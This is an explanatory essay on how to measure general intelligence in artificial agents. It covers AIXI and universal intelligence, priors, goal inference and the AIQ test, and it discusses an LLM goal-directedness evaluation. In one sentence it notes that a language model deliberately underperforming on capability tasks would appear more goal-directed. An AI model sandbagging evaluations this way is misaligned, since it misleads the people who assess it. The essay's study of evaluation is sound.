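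They then give this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiply the weights of all ordinary environments by ε/2, where ε is small. If ε is 0.01, the punishing environment outweighs the ordinary mixture by 100 to 1. Every environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate prior for AIXI.

While AIXI follows the policy, its observations are equally probable in the punishing environment and in the ordinary mixture, so the odds stay at 100 to 1 in favor of the punishing environment. If AIXI deviates, it expects 0 with probability 100/101 and at most 1 with probability 1/101, so its expected reward is below 0.01. If it continues, it expects whatever the policy would normally earn, say 0.3. It therefore continues, and never finds out whether deviating would actually be punished. It has reason to deviate only if the reward it expects from the policy falls to about 0.01 or less.

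This lets any computable policy, even one that does nothing, score as close to the maximum as the evaluator likes. An AIXI that uses the same weights as the measure always gets the highest possible score, and with dogmatic weights it copies the chosen policy. Leike and Hutter discount later rewards, so they can make ε small enough for AIXI to keep copying until the remaining rewards hardly count. The policy therefore scores almost as high as AIXI.

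A simpler construction can also make an ordinary AIXI score near the minimum. Leike and Hutter build an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. If this environment has 99% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.01 and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99, so the score depends almost entirely on the first action.

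When ε is 0.01, the translator that runs ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine is only about 7 bits long. The invariance theorem applies here, as it does to Hibbard's machine, but again makes no difference.

Leike and Hutter built these machines to cause problems, and they call them unnatural. Nobody has shown that a machine chosen in good faith would rank an idle agent highest. But universality alone does not rule this out, so an evaluator needs another reason to trust a particular machine.

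### Simple machines and training

Legg and Veness accept that bad machines exist, but expect a fairly simple and natural one to give sensible results. Their own test uses BF, a programming language with just eight symbols. It ranked a handful of learning programs in the order they expected, and minor changes to the machine made little difference. They describe this as a single data point, but take some hope from BF being the first and only machine they tried. The result is reasonable evidence that an unremarkable machine need not produce absurd rankings, though a very different machine, such as the Prolog-like one, might still rank the programs differently.

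Nobody has a definition of "natural". An evaluator who wants the simplest machine has to measure the length of its description, but the description must be written in another language, and choosing that language raises the same problem. Leike and Hutter discuss an attempt by Müller (2010) to avoid this regress. Müller imagined moving at random from machine to machine, with a move more likely when the program that translates between the two machines is short. He found that the share of time spent on each machine never settles, so these shares can't serve as a neutral weighting of machines.

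An evaluator could instead require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a familiar one. Leike and Hutter object that the evaluator would still have to choose the familiar machine. The requirement also may not exclude the dogmatic machine. One translator is about 7 bits long. The other has to include the chosen policy, so it is long if the policy is complicated, but "do nothing" takes very few bits.

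In practice an evaluator can choose a machine and state which one it is. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) does this when it compares language models with an ideal predictor on a small machine, using programs limited to length 13, 1,024 steps and 128 memory cells. It presents these limits and the weighting as conventions. It also pairs every task with a bit-flipped copy to avoid favouring 0s over 1s. This removes one bias of the machine, and readers can judge the others because they know which machine was used.

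Legg and Veness also repeat Legg and Hutter's suggestion to let agents train on sample environments before the test. They expect very powerful agents such as AIXI to score well on any machine after such training. That seems right for the test of one move, because AIXI would try a different first action after enough samples in which its usual one proved fatal. But training would not help with the dogmatic weights, because in most of the samples deviating from the policy would earn nothing. AIXI would learn to do nothing, and it would score only slightly more than an agent that had never learned anything.

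Legg and Veness still think the choice of machine matters for more limited agents. An agent with little memory can't prepare for everything, so it would learn to deal with whatever the machine produces most often. Its score would then partly reflect how well its design suits that machine.

### Modelling the machine on the real world

A complex reference machine could resemble the real world, so that each challenge would come up in the test about as often as it does in life. Legg and Veness consider this the best choice for anyone who wants a complex machine, and suggest three-dimensional space and elementary physics as an intermediate step. They chose a simple machine because realistic ones are far harder to develop.

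Hibbard's proposal is easier to carry out. He would write the environments in an ordinary programming language, with numbers for observations and actions, and set a minimum and a maximum program length. The minimum prevents a few very short programs from dominating the score, and the maximum keeps the set finite. Numbers, unlike arbitrary symbols, can be more or less similar to each other, so an agent that has seen what happens at 20 degrees and at 22 can make a fair guess about 21. Hibbard argues that people predict the physical world in much the same way, by recognising situations similar to ones they have met before.

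Weighting environments by how often the agent will meet them is the most convincing way to justify a set of weights, because evidence can bear on it. An evaluator can observe how often a delivery robot meets stairs, but can't observe how probable an environment with a 5-bit description is. However, the resulting score is not universal, because a fish and an accountant face different challenges, and the same robot will face different ones in ten years. The score measures competence in the world as the evaluator modelled it, and a different model could change the agents' ranking.

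### Hibbard's ladder

Hibbard also objects to the weights because he thinks longer programs arguably deserve more weight than shorter ones. Occam's razor is a reason to prefer short answers, but the programs in the formula serve as questions, and longer programs tend to be harder questions. With infinitely many environments, however, the weights can't keep increasing with program length, because weights with a finite total must eventually shrink towards zero.

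Hibbard's *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* therefore replaces the weighted sum with a sequence of increasingly hard sets of environments. In each round of a guessing game, the environment produces a 0 or a 1 and the agent tries to predict it. The environment can use the agent's earlier guesses to make itself harder to predict. An agent passes if it is always right from some round onwards.

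Level m contains every environment with at most m internal states, and an agent's score is the highest level at which it passes all of them. Level 1 has four environments. One always produces 0, one always produces 1, one copies the agent's last guess, and one produces the opposite of that guess. If two agents reach the same level, the one that needs fewer rounds to become reliable ranks higher.

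The ladder gives agents time to learn and gives credit for harder environments. It also has no weights that an unusual choice of reference machine could distort, since the number of states doesn't depend on how the program is written.

Under Hibbard's measure, a single failure can decide the score. An agent that fails only one environment, at level 5, scores 4, and so does an agent that passes everything up to level 4 and almost nothing above it. A person who makes a mistake once every thousand rounds never passes level 1. Hibbard suggests accepting agents that are right in some fixed proportion of rounds, but somebody has to choose the proportion.

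The levels also grow too fast to test in full. An environment with m states has (2m)^(2m) possible tables of behaviour, which is 256 for two states and 10 billion for five, although many of these tables describe the same behaviour. Hibbard proves that some agent can pass any given level, but the agent in his proof simulates every environment on the level and discards those that contradict what it has seen. This is exhaustive search again, and the ladder doesn't penalise it, apart from ranking agents at the same level by the number of rounds they need.

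Hibbard also defines a ladder for environments with unlimited memory. Each level allows more computing time, and the evaluator has to choose the order of the time limits. The ladder avoids weights by restricting the test to one kind of task and letting the evaluator define the levels, so it still depends on a choice of environments.

### Doing without weights

Dominitz and Manski know of no serious reason to think simpler environments are more likely, and they find the word "simplicity" too vague to rely on heavily in decisions. They accept that it can have a clear meaning when comparing how much computation two algorithms need. They also cite Sterkenburg's recent defence of Occam's razor from learning theory, which does not depend on the true hypothesis being simple. That kind of defence may give a learner a reason to try simple hypotheses first, but it doesn't justify giving simple environments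 more weight in an evaluation.

An evaluator can treat the selection of environments and weights as a choice under uncertainty, where someone must choose an action without knowing which of several possible environments is the real one. The evaluator's action can be choosing an agent. Universal intelligence corresponds to the Bayesian rule, which is to assign a probability to each environment and choose the action with the highest average payoff. Decision theory also has rules that don't require probabilities.

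The least controversial step is to discard dominated agents. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This leaves both A and B, since each does better than the other in some environment.

The maximin rule picks the agent whose lowest reward across the environments is highest. The minimax-regret rule measures how much less reward an agent gets in each environment than the best available agent would, and picks the agent whose largest shortfall is smallest. Dominitz and Manski prefer minimax regret because it measures how far a choice can fall short of the best one.

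B wins by both rules in the three-environment example. But suppose the evaluator adds a fourth environment with a 10-bit program, in which A earns 0.9 and B earns 0.1.

| Rule | Three environments | With the fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A 0.256, B 0.266: B wins | A 0.257, B 0.266: B wins |
| Lowest reward | A 0.2, B 0.5: B wins | A 0.2, B 0.1: A wins |
| Largest regret | A 0.7, B 0.4: B wins | A 0.7, B 0.8: A wins |

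The new environment hardly changes the weighted sum, because its weight is only 1/1,024, but it reverses the order under the other two rules. An evaluator who doesn't use weights has to be much more careful about which environments to include.

The set can't include every computable environment, because then none of these rules could rank the agents. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates another in that set. Any two agents that earn different rewards must act differently in some situation. One can build an environment that leads to that situation and then gives a reward of 1 forever after one agent's action and 0 forever after the other's. A second environment can do the reverse. Comparing worst cases doesn't help either, because one environment always gives a reward of 0, so every agent's worst case is 0.

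Regret works as a measure in that environment, because no agent could have done better there, but it fails when mistakes are permanent. Leike describes a pair of environments with two possible first actions. In one environment, the first action leads to a reward of 1 in every later round and the second leads to no reward. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Whichever action an agent takes, it has the largest possible regret in one of the two. Choosing by coin toss halves the largest expected regret across the pair, but an agent that chooses this way will almost certainly fail in an environment that gives a reward only after one particular sequence of 20 actions.

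Leike makes regret useful again by allowing only environments in which an agent can recover from its mistakes. Roughly, an agent that has behaved as badly as possible for a long time and then switches to the best policy must have almost the same prospects as one that followed the best policy all along. If the discounting of later rewards also meets certain conditions, the average regret per round of an agent that learns to act optimally falls towards zero. But the test then has to leave out death, bankruptcy and other irreversible outcomes, and avoiding those is a large part of what most people would call good judgement.

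Even in a small set of environments, an evaluator has to measure regret against some standard. The standard can be the best agent tested, but then adding a new agent may change every agent's regret. The best possible agent would be a fixed standard, but nobody knows how well it would do in a hard environment.

Dominitz and Manski agree that the choice of environments matters. They even regard intelligence as, broadly, the ability to draw up a realistic set of possibilities. A person whose set is too small will wrongly reject some options as dominated, while one whose set is too large will keep options they should reject. Dominitz and Manski admit that this description of intelligence is still vague, because the word "realistic" is vague.

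### Rerunning the ranking

An evaluator can check whether a ranking depends on the weights by recalculating it with different ones. This takes little computation because the agents' rewards in each environment stay the same. Dominitz and Manski recommend that empirical researchers do something similar, starting with weak assumptions and strengthening them step by step, or starting with strong ones and relaxing them, to see how the conclusions change. For agents, the weakest assumption is to use no weights, which ranks one agent above another only if it dominates the other in the environments tested.

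Next, the evaluator lets the program lengths vary by a bit or two. This starts with adding up the weighted leads for A and for B. A's lead in the first environment is worth 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. B's leads in the other two are together worth 0.156 × 0.7, or about 0.109. If every length could be wrong by one bit, the true weights might be twice as large where A leads and half as large where B leads. To be sure that B is still ahead, B's total would have to be more than four times A's, and it is only 1.09 times as large. If the lengths could be wrong by 100 bits, B's total would have to be about 10⁶⁰ times as large. A change of machine could cause an error of that size if the translators between the two machines were each 100 bits long.

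Leaving out one environment at a time shows whether the result depends on any single environment. B loses its lead if the evaluator drops either the second or the third. Including an agent that does nothing and one that acts at random is also a useful check. If either ranks near the top, the weights may be dogmatic, or the environments may give similar rewards whatever an agent does.

These checks can't cover every possible weighting, since some weighting will always reverse the order of two agents if each is better in some environment. The evaluator should therefore list the weightings that people might seriously defend, before seeing the results, to avoid picking ones that suit a favourite. If one agent leads under all of them, the ranking is fairly safe for the environments tested. If the lead changes, as it does for A and B, the evaluator can report the weight at which it changes. A leads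 if the first environment deserves more than 64% of the weight, and B leads if it deserves less.

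## Establishing what the agent is trying to achieve

An agent's reward measures its competence only if the agent was pursuing that reward. If it was pursuing something else, no choice of weights for the environments will correct the score. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor illustrates this with a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical agent whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. It would be a mistake to call this agent stupid for making few staples.

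Suppose agents P and S each get enough wire for 1,000 paperclips or 1,000 staples. P wants paperclips and makes 990. S wants staples but ruins most of its wire and makes 100. A test that counts staples gives S 100 points and P none, although P achieved 99% of what it could and S only 10%. P also gets the same score as a machine that can't bend wire.

A test score can sometimes show that an agent isn't trying to answer correctly. On a true-or-false test with 100 questions, flipping a coin would get about 50 right, and would get all 100 wrong only about once in 10³⁰ tests. An agent that gets every question wrong therefore almost certainly knows the answers. Usually the score gives no such clue. An agent that knows the answers but picks its responses for reasons unrelated to the questions will score about 50, just like one that knows nothing.

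### Every policy is optimal for some reward

The evaluator could watch the agent and look for a reward that its behaviour maximises. Such a reward exists for every policy. For example, the reward can be 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy specifies for that situation, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets the maximum reward every time, so the policy is optimal for this reward. If the policy is sometimes random, the reward can be 1 for any action it might select.

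By this standard, a stone is perfect if the goal is to lie still, as is S if the goal is to ruin wire in exactly the way it does. A reward that is always 0 proves the point more briefly, since every policy then earns the maximum. The evaluator therefore needs a reason to prefer some goals over others.

Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour usually assume that the agent acts optimally apart from random slips. These slips tend to average out over many observations, but systematic errors don't, so someone who wants to save but overspends every month will appear to prefer spending.

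### Separating goals from mistakes

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits an agent's behaviour into a reward and a planner. The planner is the rule that turns the reward into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill and all its biases. The table gives five ways to split S's behaviour, with a score from 0% (the lowest possible reward) to 100% (the highest).

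| Planner | Reward | S's score |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to maximise the reward, but is clumsy | 1 per staple | 10% |
| Does what S does, whatever the reward | Always 0 | No room for improvement |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what S does | 100% |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what S does | 0% |
| Tries to minimise the reward, but is clumsy | −1 per staple | 90% |

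All five predict the same behaviour in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the agent's whole policy, so further observation can't distinguish between them. The same behaviour can count as flawless or as bad as possible, depending on the goal the evaluator assigns to the agent.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which row is correct. Suppose the shortest program for S's policy is 10,000 bits long. A planner and its reward, plus a few bits of code to apply one to the other, make a program for that policy, so together they can't be much shorter than 10,000 bits. The second, third and fourth rows each consist of the policy plus a short instruction, so they are close to that minimum and simplicity can't rule them out. Simplicity doesn't separate the first and last rows either, because they differ only by two minus signs. One may be a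 few bits shorter, but a different reference machine could reverse that.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any explanation people would find reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which behaviours are mistakes and how large they are. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable explanation would have to state the size of this bias and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

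This last claim is a conjecture. A critic objected that the reasonable explanation could be very long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, in which case the degenerate explanations would be slightly longer because they would contain it. The critic added that similar reasoning would count against physics, where one can replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. Armstrong agreed that this part of the argument had less formal support, but pointed out that the minus signs remain a problem. He is right about that, because the reversed explanation is about as long as the original, however long that is.

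To choose between the rows, the evaluator needs an assumption about what agents want or what mistakes they make, and can't get it from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. People make such assumptions all the time. When a chess player leaves a queen undefended, spectators assume the player blundered rather than wanted to lose. That assumption is reasonable for a human player, but there is less reason to trust it for an unfamiliar animal or machine.

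### Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence

The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure that doesn't require the evaluator to know the goal in advance. It gives credit for a goal only if the goal is much cheaper to describe than the behaviour needed to achieve it. For a given goal and prior, the measure is

g = cost of the cheapest policy that does at least as well − cost of the goal − cost of the prior

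The penalty for the prior (the agent's starting beliefs) is its distance in bits from a standard prior that favours simple environments. Suppose the goal has a complexity of 20 bits, the prior's penalty is 30 bits, and the simplest policy that does at least as well as the agent has a complexity of 200 bits. Then g is 200 − 20 − 30 = 150 bits. The agent's goal-directed intelligence is the largest value of g across all combinations of goal and prior.

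A strong chess program can have a high g because the rules of chess are short and no short program plays as well. A stone can't, because its own short program always counts among those that do at least as well, and g can't exceed that program's length. A long list of random moves takes a long program to produce, but only a goal that contains the list would require those particular moves. For a simple goal, a clumsy policy usually has a lower g than an optimal one because a shorter program can match it.

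One commenter objected that every policy can be given the made-up goal of doing whatever it already does, and that a policy can never be much more complex than this goal. Kosoy agreed that this is true of the made-up goal, which gives a g of about 0, but replied that other goals can give a much higher g, which answers the objection for goals.

Kosoy says that the penalty on the prior also stops evaluators from hiding the policy in the prior, but the penalty in her formula may be too small. The dogmatic prior described earlier, which punishes any departure from a chosen policy, still gives the ordinary mixture a weight of 1/101. It therefore differs from that mixture by at most log₂ 101, or about 7 bits, however complicated the chosen policy is. If the mixture is Kosoy's standard prior, a long and pointless policy could apparently get a high g, because any policy that does as well under the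 dogmatic prior must copy most of the pointless one.

### Resource prices and reference machines

One version of the measure also penalizes a policy for computation. Kosoy counts the length of the program, the time and memory it needs to act, and the time and memory needed to prepare it, which correspond to training. She takes the logarithm of the times and multiplies each quantity by a weight. Because of the logarithm, searching through all strings of n bits adds about as much to the penalty as storing n bits.

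The penalty on computation time affects g. Suppose two policies perform equally well. One stores its answers, using a 190-bit program and 2¹⁰ steps of computation. The other searches for them, using a 60-bit program and 2⁷⁰ steps. If each doubling of the time adds 1 bit to a policy's total, the first policy totals 200 bits and the second 130. If it adds 2 bits, the totals are 210 and 200. With the goal and prior still at 20 and 30 bits, g rises from 80 to 150 as the penalty increases. Kosoy claims that raising such penalties can lower g by no more than a constant.

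These penalties are based on the least computation any policy needs to perform as well as the agent, not on the computation the agent actually uses. So g, like universal intelligence, ignores how long the agent takes to choose its moves.

In another version, which counts only program length, Kosoy claims that changing the reference machine changes g by at most a constant. This is an advantage over universal intelligence, where extra bits of program length divide an environment's weight by a large factor. But the constant can still matter. If translating between two machines takes a 100-bit program in each direction, each of the three program-length terms in g could change by up to about 100 bits, so g could change by up to about 300. That could reduce a g of 150 to 0, but would hardly affect a g of a million.

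A high g would not necessarily identify the agent's goal because, as a commenter pointed out, the same policy can be optimal for two different goals. Kosoy answered that the aim is to find behaviour that serves the agent's goal, which may not require identifying the goal exactly. She conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals in this sense, but thought her formal statement of it was probably false.

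To calculate g, an evaluator would need to know what the agent would do in every situation, consider every goal and prior, and find the simplest policy for each. If complexity means program length alone, no general procedure can find that policy. If it also includes computation, the search can in principle be finite, but there are about 10⁶⁰ strings of 200 bits to consider. Stopping early can make the estimate too high or too low, because finding a simpler policy would lower g for a given goal, while finding a better choice of goal could raise it. Kosoy notes that with the goal and prior fixed, g is essentially optimization power applied to policies. To fix them, however, the evaluator would first have to establish what the agent is trying to achieve.

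### Scoring the means to most goals

Taylor proposes scoring agents on convergent instrumental goals, which are things that help with almost any goal, such as acquiring energy. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would both benefit from more energy, so an evaluator could compare them without knowing which was which. Taylor would judge agents by what they tend to achieve, much as universal intelligence averages over environments, so that bad luck doesn't make a sensible agent look stupid. She offers this as a rough definition.

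The measure is most useful when agents have large, long-term goals. Taylor notes that an impatient agent would gather little because it wants results at once, and an agent that wanted to die as soon as possible would gather almost nothing. A person who wants a quiet life may also get a low score while achieving everything they want.

Timing matters too, because agents gather resources in order to use them up. An evaluator who measures P's stock of energy and wire just before production starts may find plenty, but after production P has little except paperclips. The evaluator therefore has to measure at the right moment or count everything the agent ever acquired.

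Limits on what an agent is willing to do can also lower its score. A trader who refuses to commit fraud may end up with less money than an equally capable one who is willing to. A commenter pointed out that some tasks, such as answering a mathematics question, consist of a single step and leave no time to gather anything.

The evaluator still has to choose which resources to count and how much each is worth. If one agent collects more energy and another more money, their ranking depends on how much the evaluator values energy relative to money.

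### Testing whether choices are consistent

Psychologists can test some aspects of decision-making without knowing what a person wants, by checking whether the person's choices are consistent with each other. In *Decision-making competence* (2005), Parker and Fischhoff gave a set of such tests, made up of seven tasks, to 110 men aged 19 in a long-running study. The study had recruited some of them because their fathers had a history of substance abuse.

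| Task | What participants did | Standard for a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to framing | Chose between the same options, described in two ways | Same choice both times |
| Resistance to sunk costs | Decided whether to continue with something they had partly paid for | Ignoring money they couldn't get back |
| Applying decision rules | Chose products for people with stated preferences | Following the stated rule |
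| Under/overconfidence | Answered true-or-false questions and rated their confidence | Average confidence equal to the share of correct answers |
| Consistency in risk perception | Estimated the probabilities of related events | Estimates that obey probability theory |
| Recognising social norms | Estimated how many of their peers would accept various misdeeds | Estimates in the same order as their peers' answers |
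| Path independence | Chose between sure amounts and gambles | Choices that obey an axiom of rational choice |

Parker and Fischhoff report small positive correlations between the tasks, meaning that people who did well on one tended to do slightly better on the others. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) used six of the tasks and an adult version of them, and found average correlations between tasks of 0.13 for a further 416 people aged 19 and 0.15 for 214 people aged 30. A correlation of 0.13 means that performance on one task accounts for less than 2% of the variation in performance on another.

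Short tests explain part of this. The original sunk-cost test had only two questions, and its internal consistency was 0.03, where 1 would be perfect. The overall score was more stable. Among 146 people who took the test at 19 and again, in its adult version, at 30, the two scores correlated at 0.50, or 0.33 after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. People with higher scores also reported less risky behaviour, and in the original study the score improved on predictions from general cognitive ability alone. The tests therefore seem to measure something real and fairly lasting.

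But only some of the tasks measure consistency alone. In *Decision-Making Competence*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020) describe a sunk-cost question about a $200 ring on which the buyer has already paid $100. A shop across the street sells the same ring for $90. Buying it there saves $10, even though the first shop won't refund the $100. This is the better choice for someone who cares only about the ring and the money, but a buyer may prefer to stay loyal to the first shop.

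Path independence came closer to a pure test of consistency, but the researchers dropped it because its results had no consistent relationship with the other tasks. Parker and Weller (2015), in *Greater decision-making competence is associated with greater expected-value sensitivity*, later scored the same kind of choices by how often participants chose the option with the higher average payoff. They found a correlation of 0.28 between this score and the overall score from the other six tasks. The choices became more informative once the researchers assumed that people wanted more money.

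Consistency is also weak evidence of achievement. An agent that never acts is perfectly consistent, and so is one that carefully pursues its goal based on false beliefs about the world.

An apparent inconsistency may be sensible, too. People may rate a team more highly when told that it succeeds 60% of the time than when told that it fails 40% of the time. One possible explanation, which Parker and colleagues mention, is that speakers tend to use success rates for successful teams, so the wording itself may carry information. Almost any inconsistency disappears if the options are described in enough detail. Choosing tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday is inconsistent only if the day doesn't matter. The evaluator has to decide which differences should matter, which is another normative assumption.

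### Giving the agent a goal

The third approach is to give the agent a goal, either by instruction or through reward. The task of applying decision rules already does this. In one question, Lisa wants the DVD player with the highest average rating, and the participant has to find it. One player has ratings of 4, 4, 2 and 4, which average 3.5, and none of the other four does better. The participant doesn't have to want a DVD player or agree with Lisa's rule, but does have to try to answer correctly.

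Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this willingness separately from ability. They define goal-directedness as

(actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of the agent's abilities − random score)

A value of 1 means the agent did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

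In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes. A single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 measurements is typically off by only about 0.2 cm.

To find out what the model is capable of, the researchers have it estimate block heights in a separate task and record its errors. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. If the simulated agent's towers average 17 cm, the model's average 16 cm, and towers of two randomly picked blocks average 15 cm, the model's goal-directedness is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5. A model whose measurement errors limited it to an average of 16 cm would score 1 for the same average height.

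Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Most were not fully goal-directed, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. Developers have since released much more capable models, so these results are weak evidence about current systems, but evaluators can apply the method to newer ones.

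A low value doesn't necessarily mean that the model is unwilling. Somebody who can juggle and ride a bicycle may be unable to do both at once, however hard they try. Combining abilities is itself an ability, which the simulation assumes the model has. The measure can also err in the other direction, since a model that deliberately underperformed on the separate tasks would seem less able and therefore more goal-directed.

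Evidence from inside the model could help, since Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares a model's actions with an optimal policy, changes the environment in controlled ways, sets tasks with several goals, and probes the model's internal representations. A probe is typically a small program used to read information, such as a target's location, from the model's internal activity. If it succeeds, the information is there, but further experiments are needed to show whether the model uses it to choose its actions.

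An evaluator can also change the goal and see whether the behaviour changes with it. To distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit, psychologists similarly make a reward less valuable and check whether a person or animal stops working for it. The evaluator could offer P wire, which it can use to make more paperclips, in exchange for staples. If P then makes staples, and switches to nails when the evaluator rewards those instead, its output starts to provide evidence of its competence at making both. If P keeps making paperclips, it may not have understood the offer, or the reward may have been too small, so its staple count is still weak evidence of its intelligence.

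## Estimating the score from randomly generated environments

Legg and Veness tested learning programs built to maximise reward, so there was little doubt about what these agents were trying to achieve. They still had to estimate the score. Their test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), approximates universal intelligence much as a pollster approximates public opinion, by drawing a random sample and averaging. The evaluator does the following:

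1. Draw random symbols of the programming language BF until the symbol that ends a program comes up.
2. Remove pointless code, such as a plus followed by a minus, and discard the program if it never reads the agent's actions or never writes any output.
3. Run the program as an environment. At each step it reads the agent's actions and writes a reward between −100 and 100 and an observation. Discard it if it ever needs more than 1,000 computing steps to do this.
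4. Let the agent interact with the environment for a fixed number of steps, such as 100,000, and record its average reward.
5. Repeat this for thousands of programs and average the results.

The BF program ",.." reads an action and writes it twice, once as the reward and once as the observation. Suppose the agent has five actions, numbered 0 to 4, and the test converts these numbers to rewards of −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100. The agent then does best by always choosing action 4. Longer programs can make the reward depend on earlier actions, and they can include chance by using a symbol that Legg and Veness added to the language.

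### Random drawing in place of weights

Drawing programs at random reproduces the weights in the formula for universal intelligence, because each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program. In 32,000 draws, the 2-, 3- and 5-bit programs from the earlier example would come up about 8,000, 4,000 and 1,000 times. Agent A earned 0.9 in the first environment and 0.2 in each of the others, so its scores over all the draws would add up to about 8,200. Dividing by 32,000 gives 0.256, the same as the weighted sum.

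The two methods differ when several programs produce the same environment, although the shortest program usually still contributes most of the weight. If an environment has one 3-bit program and two 5-bit programs, random drawing gives it a weight of 1/8 + 2/32 = 3/16, while the original formula counts only the shortest program and gives the environment 1/8.

This means the evaluator doesn't have to search for the shortest programs. Legg and Veness note that the C-test, an earlier test that uses letter sequences, required running more than two trillion programs to establish the complexity of one 15-symbol program. The drawback is that an AIQ evaluator learns only the length of one of an environment's programs, not the environment's complexity.

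### What the shortcuts change

The limit of 1,000 computing steps excludes environments that need a lot of computation, even if their programs are short. About 90% of programs stay within the limit, and raising it had no measurable effect on the results.

Legg and Hutter capped the total reward in each environment at 1, but nobody can check in general whether a random program will stay within such a cap. AIQ instead caps the reward per step and ends each episode after a fixed number of steps. Legg and Veness considered discounting later rewards but decided against it for long episodes, because discounting gives the least weight to the last steps, when the agent has learned the most. The evaluator must therefore choose an episode length, which is the kind of parameter Legg and Hutter had wanted to avoid.

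AIQ also uses the first bit of each program to decide whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards. An agent that acts at random therefore scores 0 on average. An environment that gives a reward of 100 whatever the agent does is as likely as one that always gives −100, so these environments cancel out instead of raising every agent's score. They also keep even a perfect agent's score below 100.

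### Which programs scored highest

Legg and Veness tested six agents, using 10,000 programs per test for all but the slowest, MC-AIXI.

| Agent | How it chooses actions |
|---|---|
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually takes the action with the highest average reward so far, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Uses Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action after each observation |
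| Q(λ) | Does the same, but also credits earlier actions for a reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ), but adjusts its own learning rate |
| MC-AIXI | Learns a model of the environment and plans by simulating possible futures |

In episodes of 100,000 steps, the scores rose in the order of the table. The researchers expected this order because each agent is more sophisticated than the one before, and MC-AIXI approximates AIXI, which has the highest possible universal intelligence. In shorter episodes, all the learning agents scored lower and MC-AIXI lost its lead, so the ranking depends on episode length. MC-AIXI's complicated model seems to take longer to learn. Legg and Veness tried to modify the agent to do equally well in short episodes, but failed.

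An agent's score also depends on how much computation it is allowed. In episodes of 50,000 steps, MC-AIXI's score rose consistently when it could simulate more futures before each action. Letting its model use a longer stretch of the past seemed to stop helping beyond a certain point, although the measurements were too imprecise to be sure. AIQ limits the environment's computation but not the agent's, so it did not penalize MC-AIXI for the extra search.

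The researchers also tried many settings for each agent and reported the best, and AIQ does not charge for that work either.

### How many environments it takes

Suppose an agent's results have a standard deviation of 50 points across environments. The standard error of its average over n environments is 50/√n, or 0.5 points for 10,000 environments. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average, so for an average of 52 it runs from about 51 to 53.

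Comparing two agents is harder, because both scores contain error. If each agent gets its own random sample of n environments, the variance of the difference between their averages is 2 × 50²/n, or 5,000/n. To separate agents that are 0.2 points apart, the standard error of the difference must be at most 0.2/1.96, or about 0.1. That takes about 480,000 environments per agent.

Testing both agents in the same environments removes the need for most of these samples, because an easy sample raises both scores and changes the difference between them less. If their results correlate at 0.9, the variance of the difference falls by a factor of ten, to 500/n, and about 48,000 shared environments are enough. With that many, a true difference of 0.2 would still reach statistical significance only about half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about twice as many environments.

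Legg and Veness combined shared environments with two other techniques to reduce the error. In one, they sorted programs into groups by length and by the symbols they contained, then drew more from the groups whose results varied most. When they tested HLQ(λ), programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40% of the ordinary distribution but only 20% of the sample. The calculation corrects for this by weighting each group by its share of the ordinary distribution, so the results for short programs count double. Sampling this way made the estimate about four times as efficient.

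The other technique was to run every program twice, once with its rewards reversed. When the random agent is lucky in one run, it tends to be unlucky in the other, so the errors largely cancel. For agents that learn, the gain was usually less than a factor of 1.5.

### Vadinský's reproduction

*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) repeated the experiments with newly drawn programs. The table shows how far the new scores were from the original ones, which came from the earlier slides *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (Vadinský, 2016).

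| Agent | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The ranking stayed the same. At 100,000 steps, the first four agents all scored lower than before by almost the same amount, about a point, so the gaps between them hardly changed. The scores dropped perhaps because the new programs were slightly harder.

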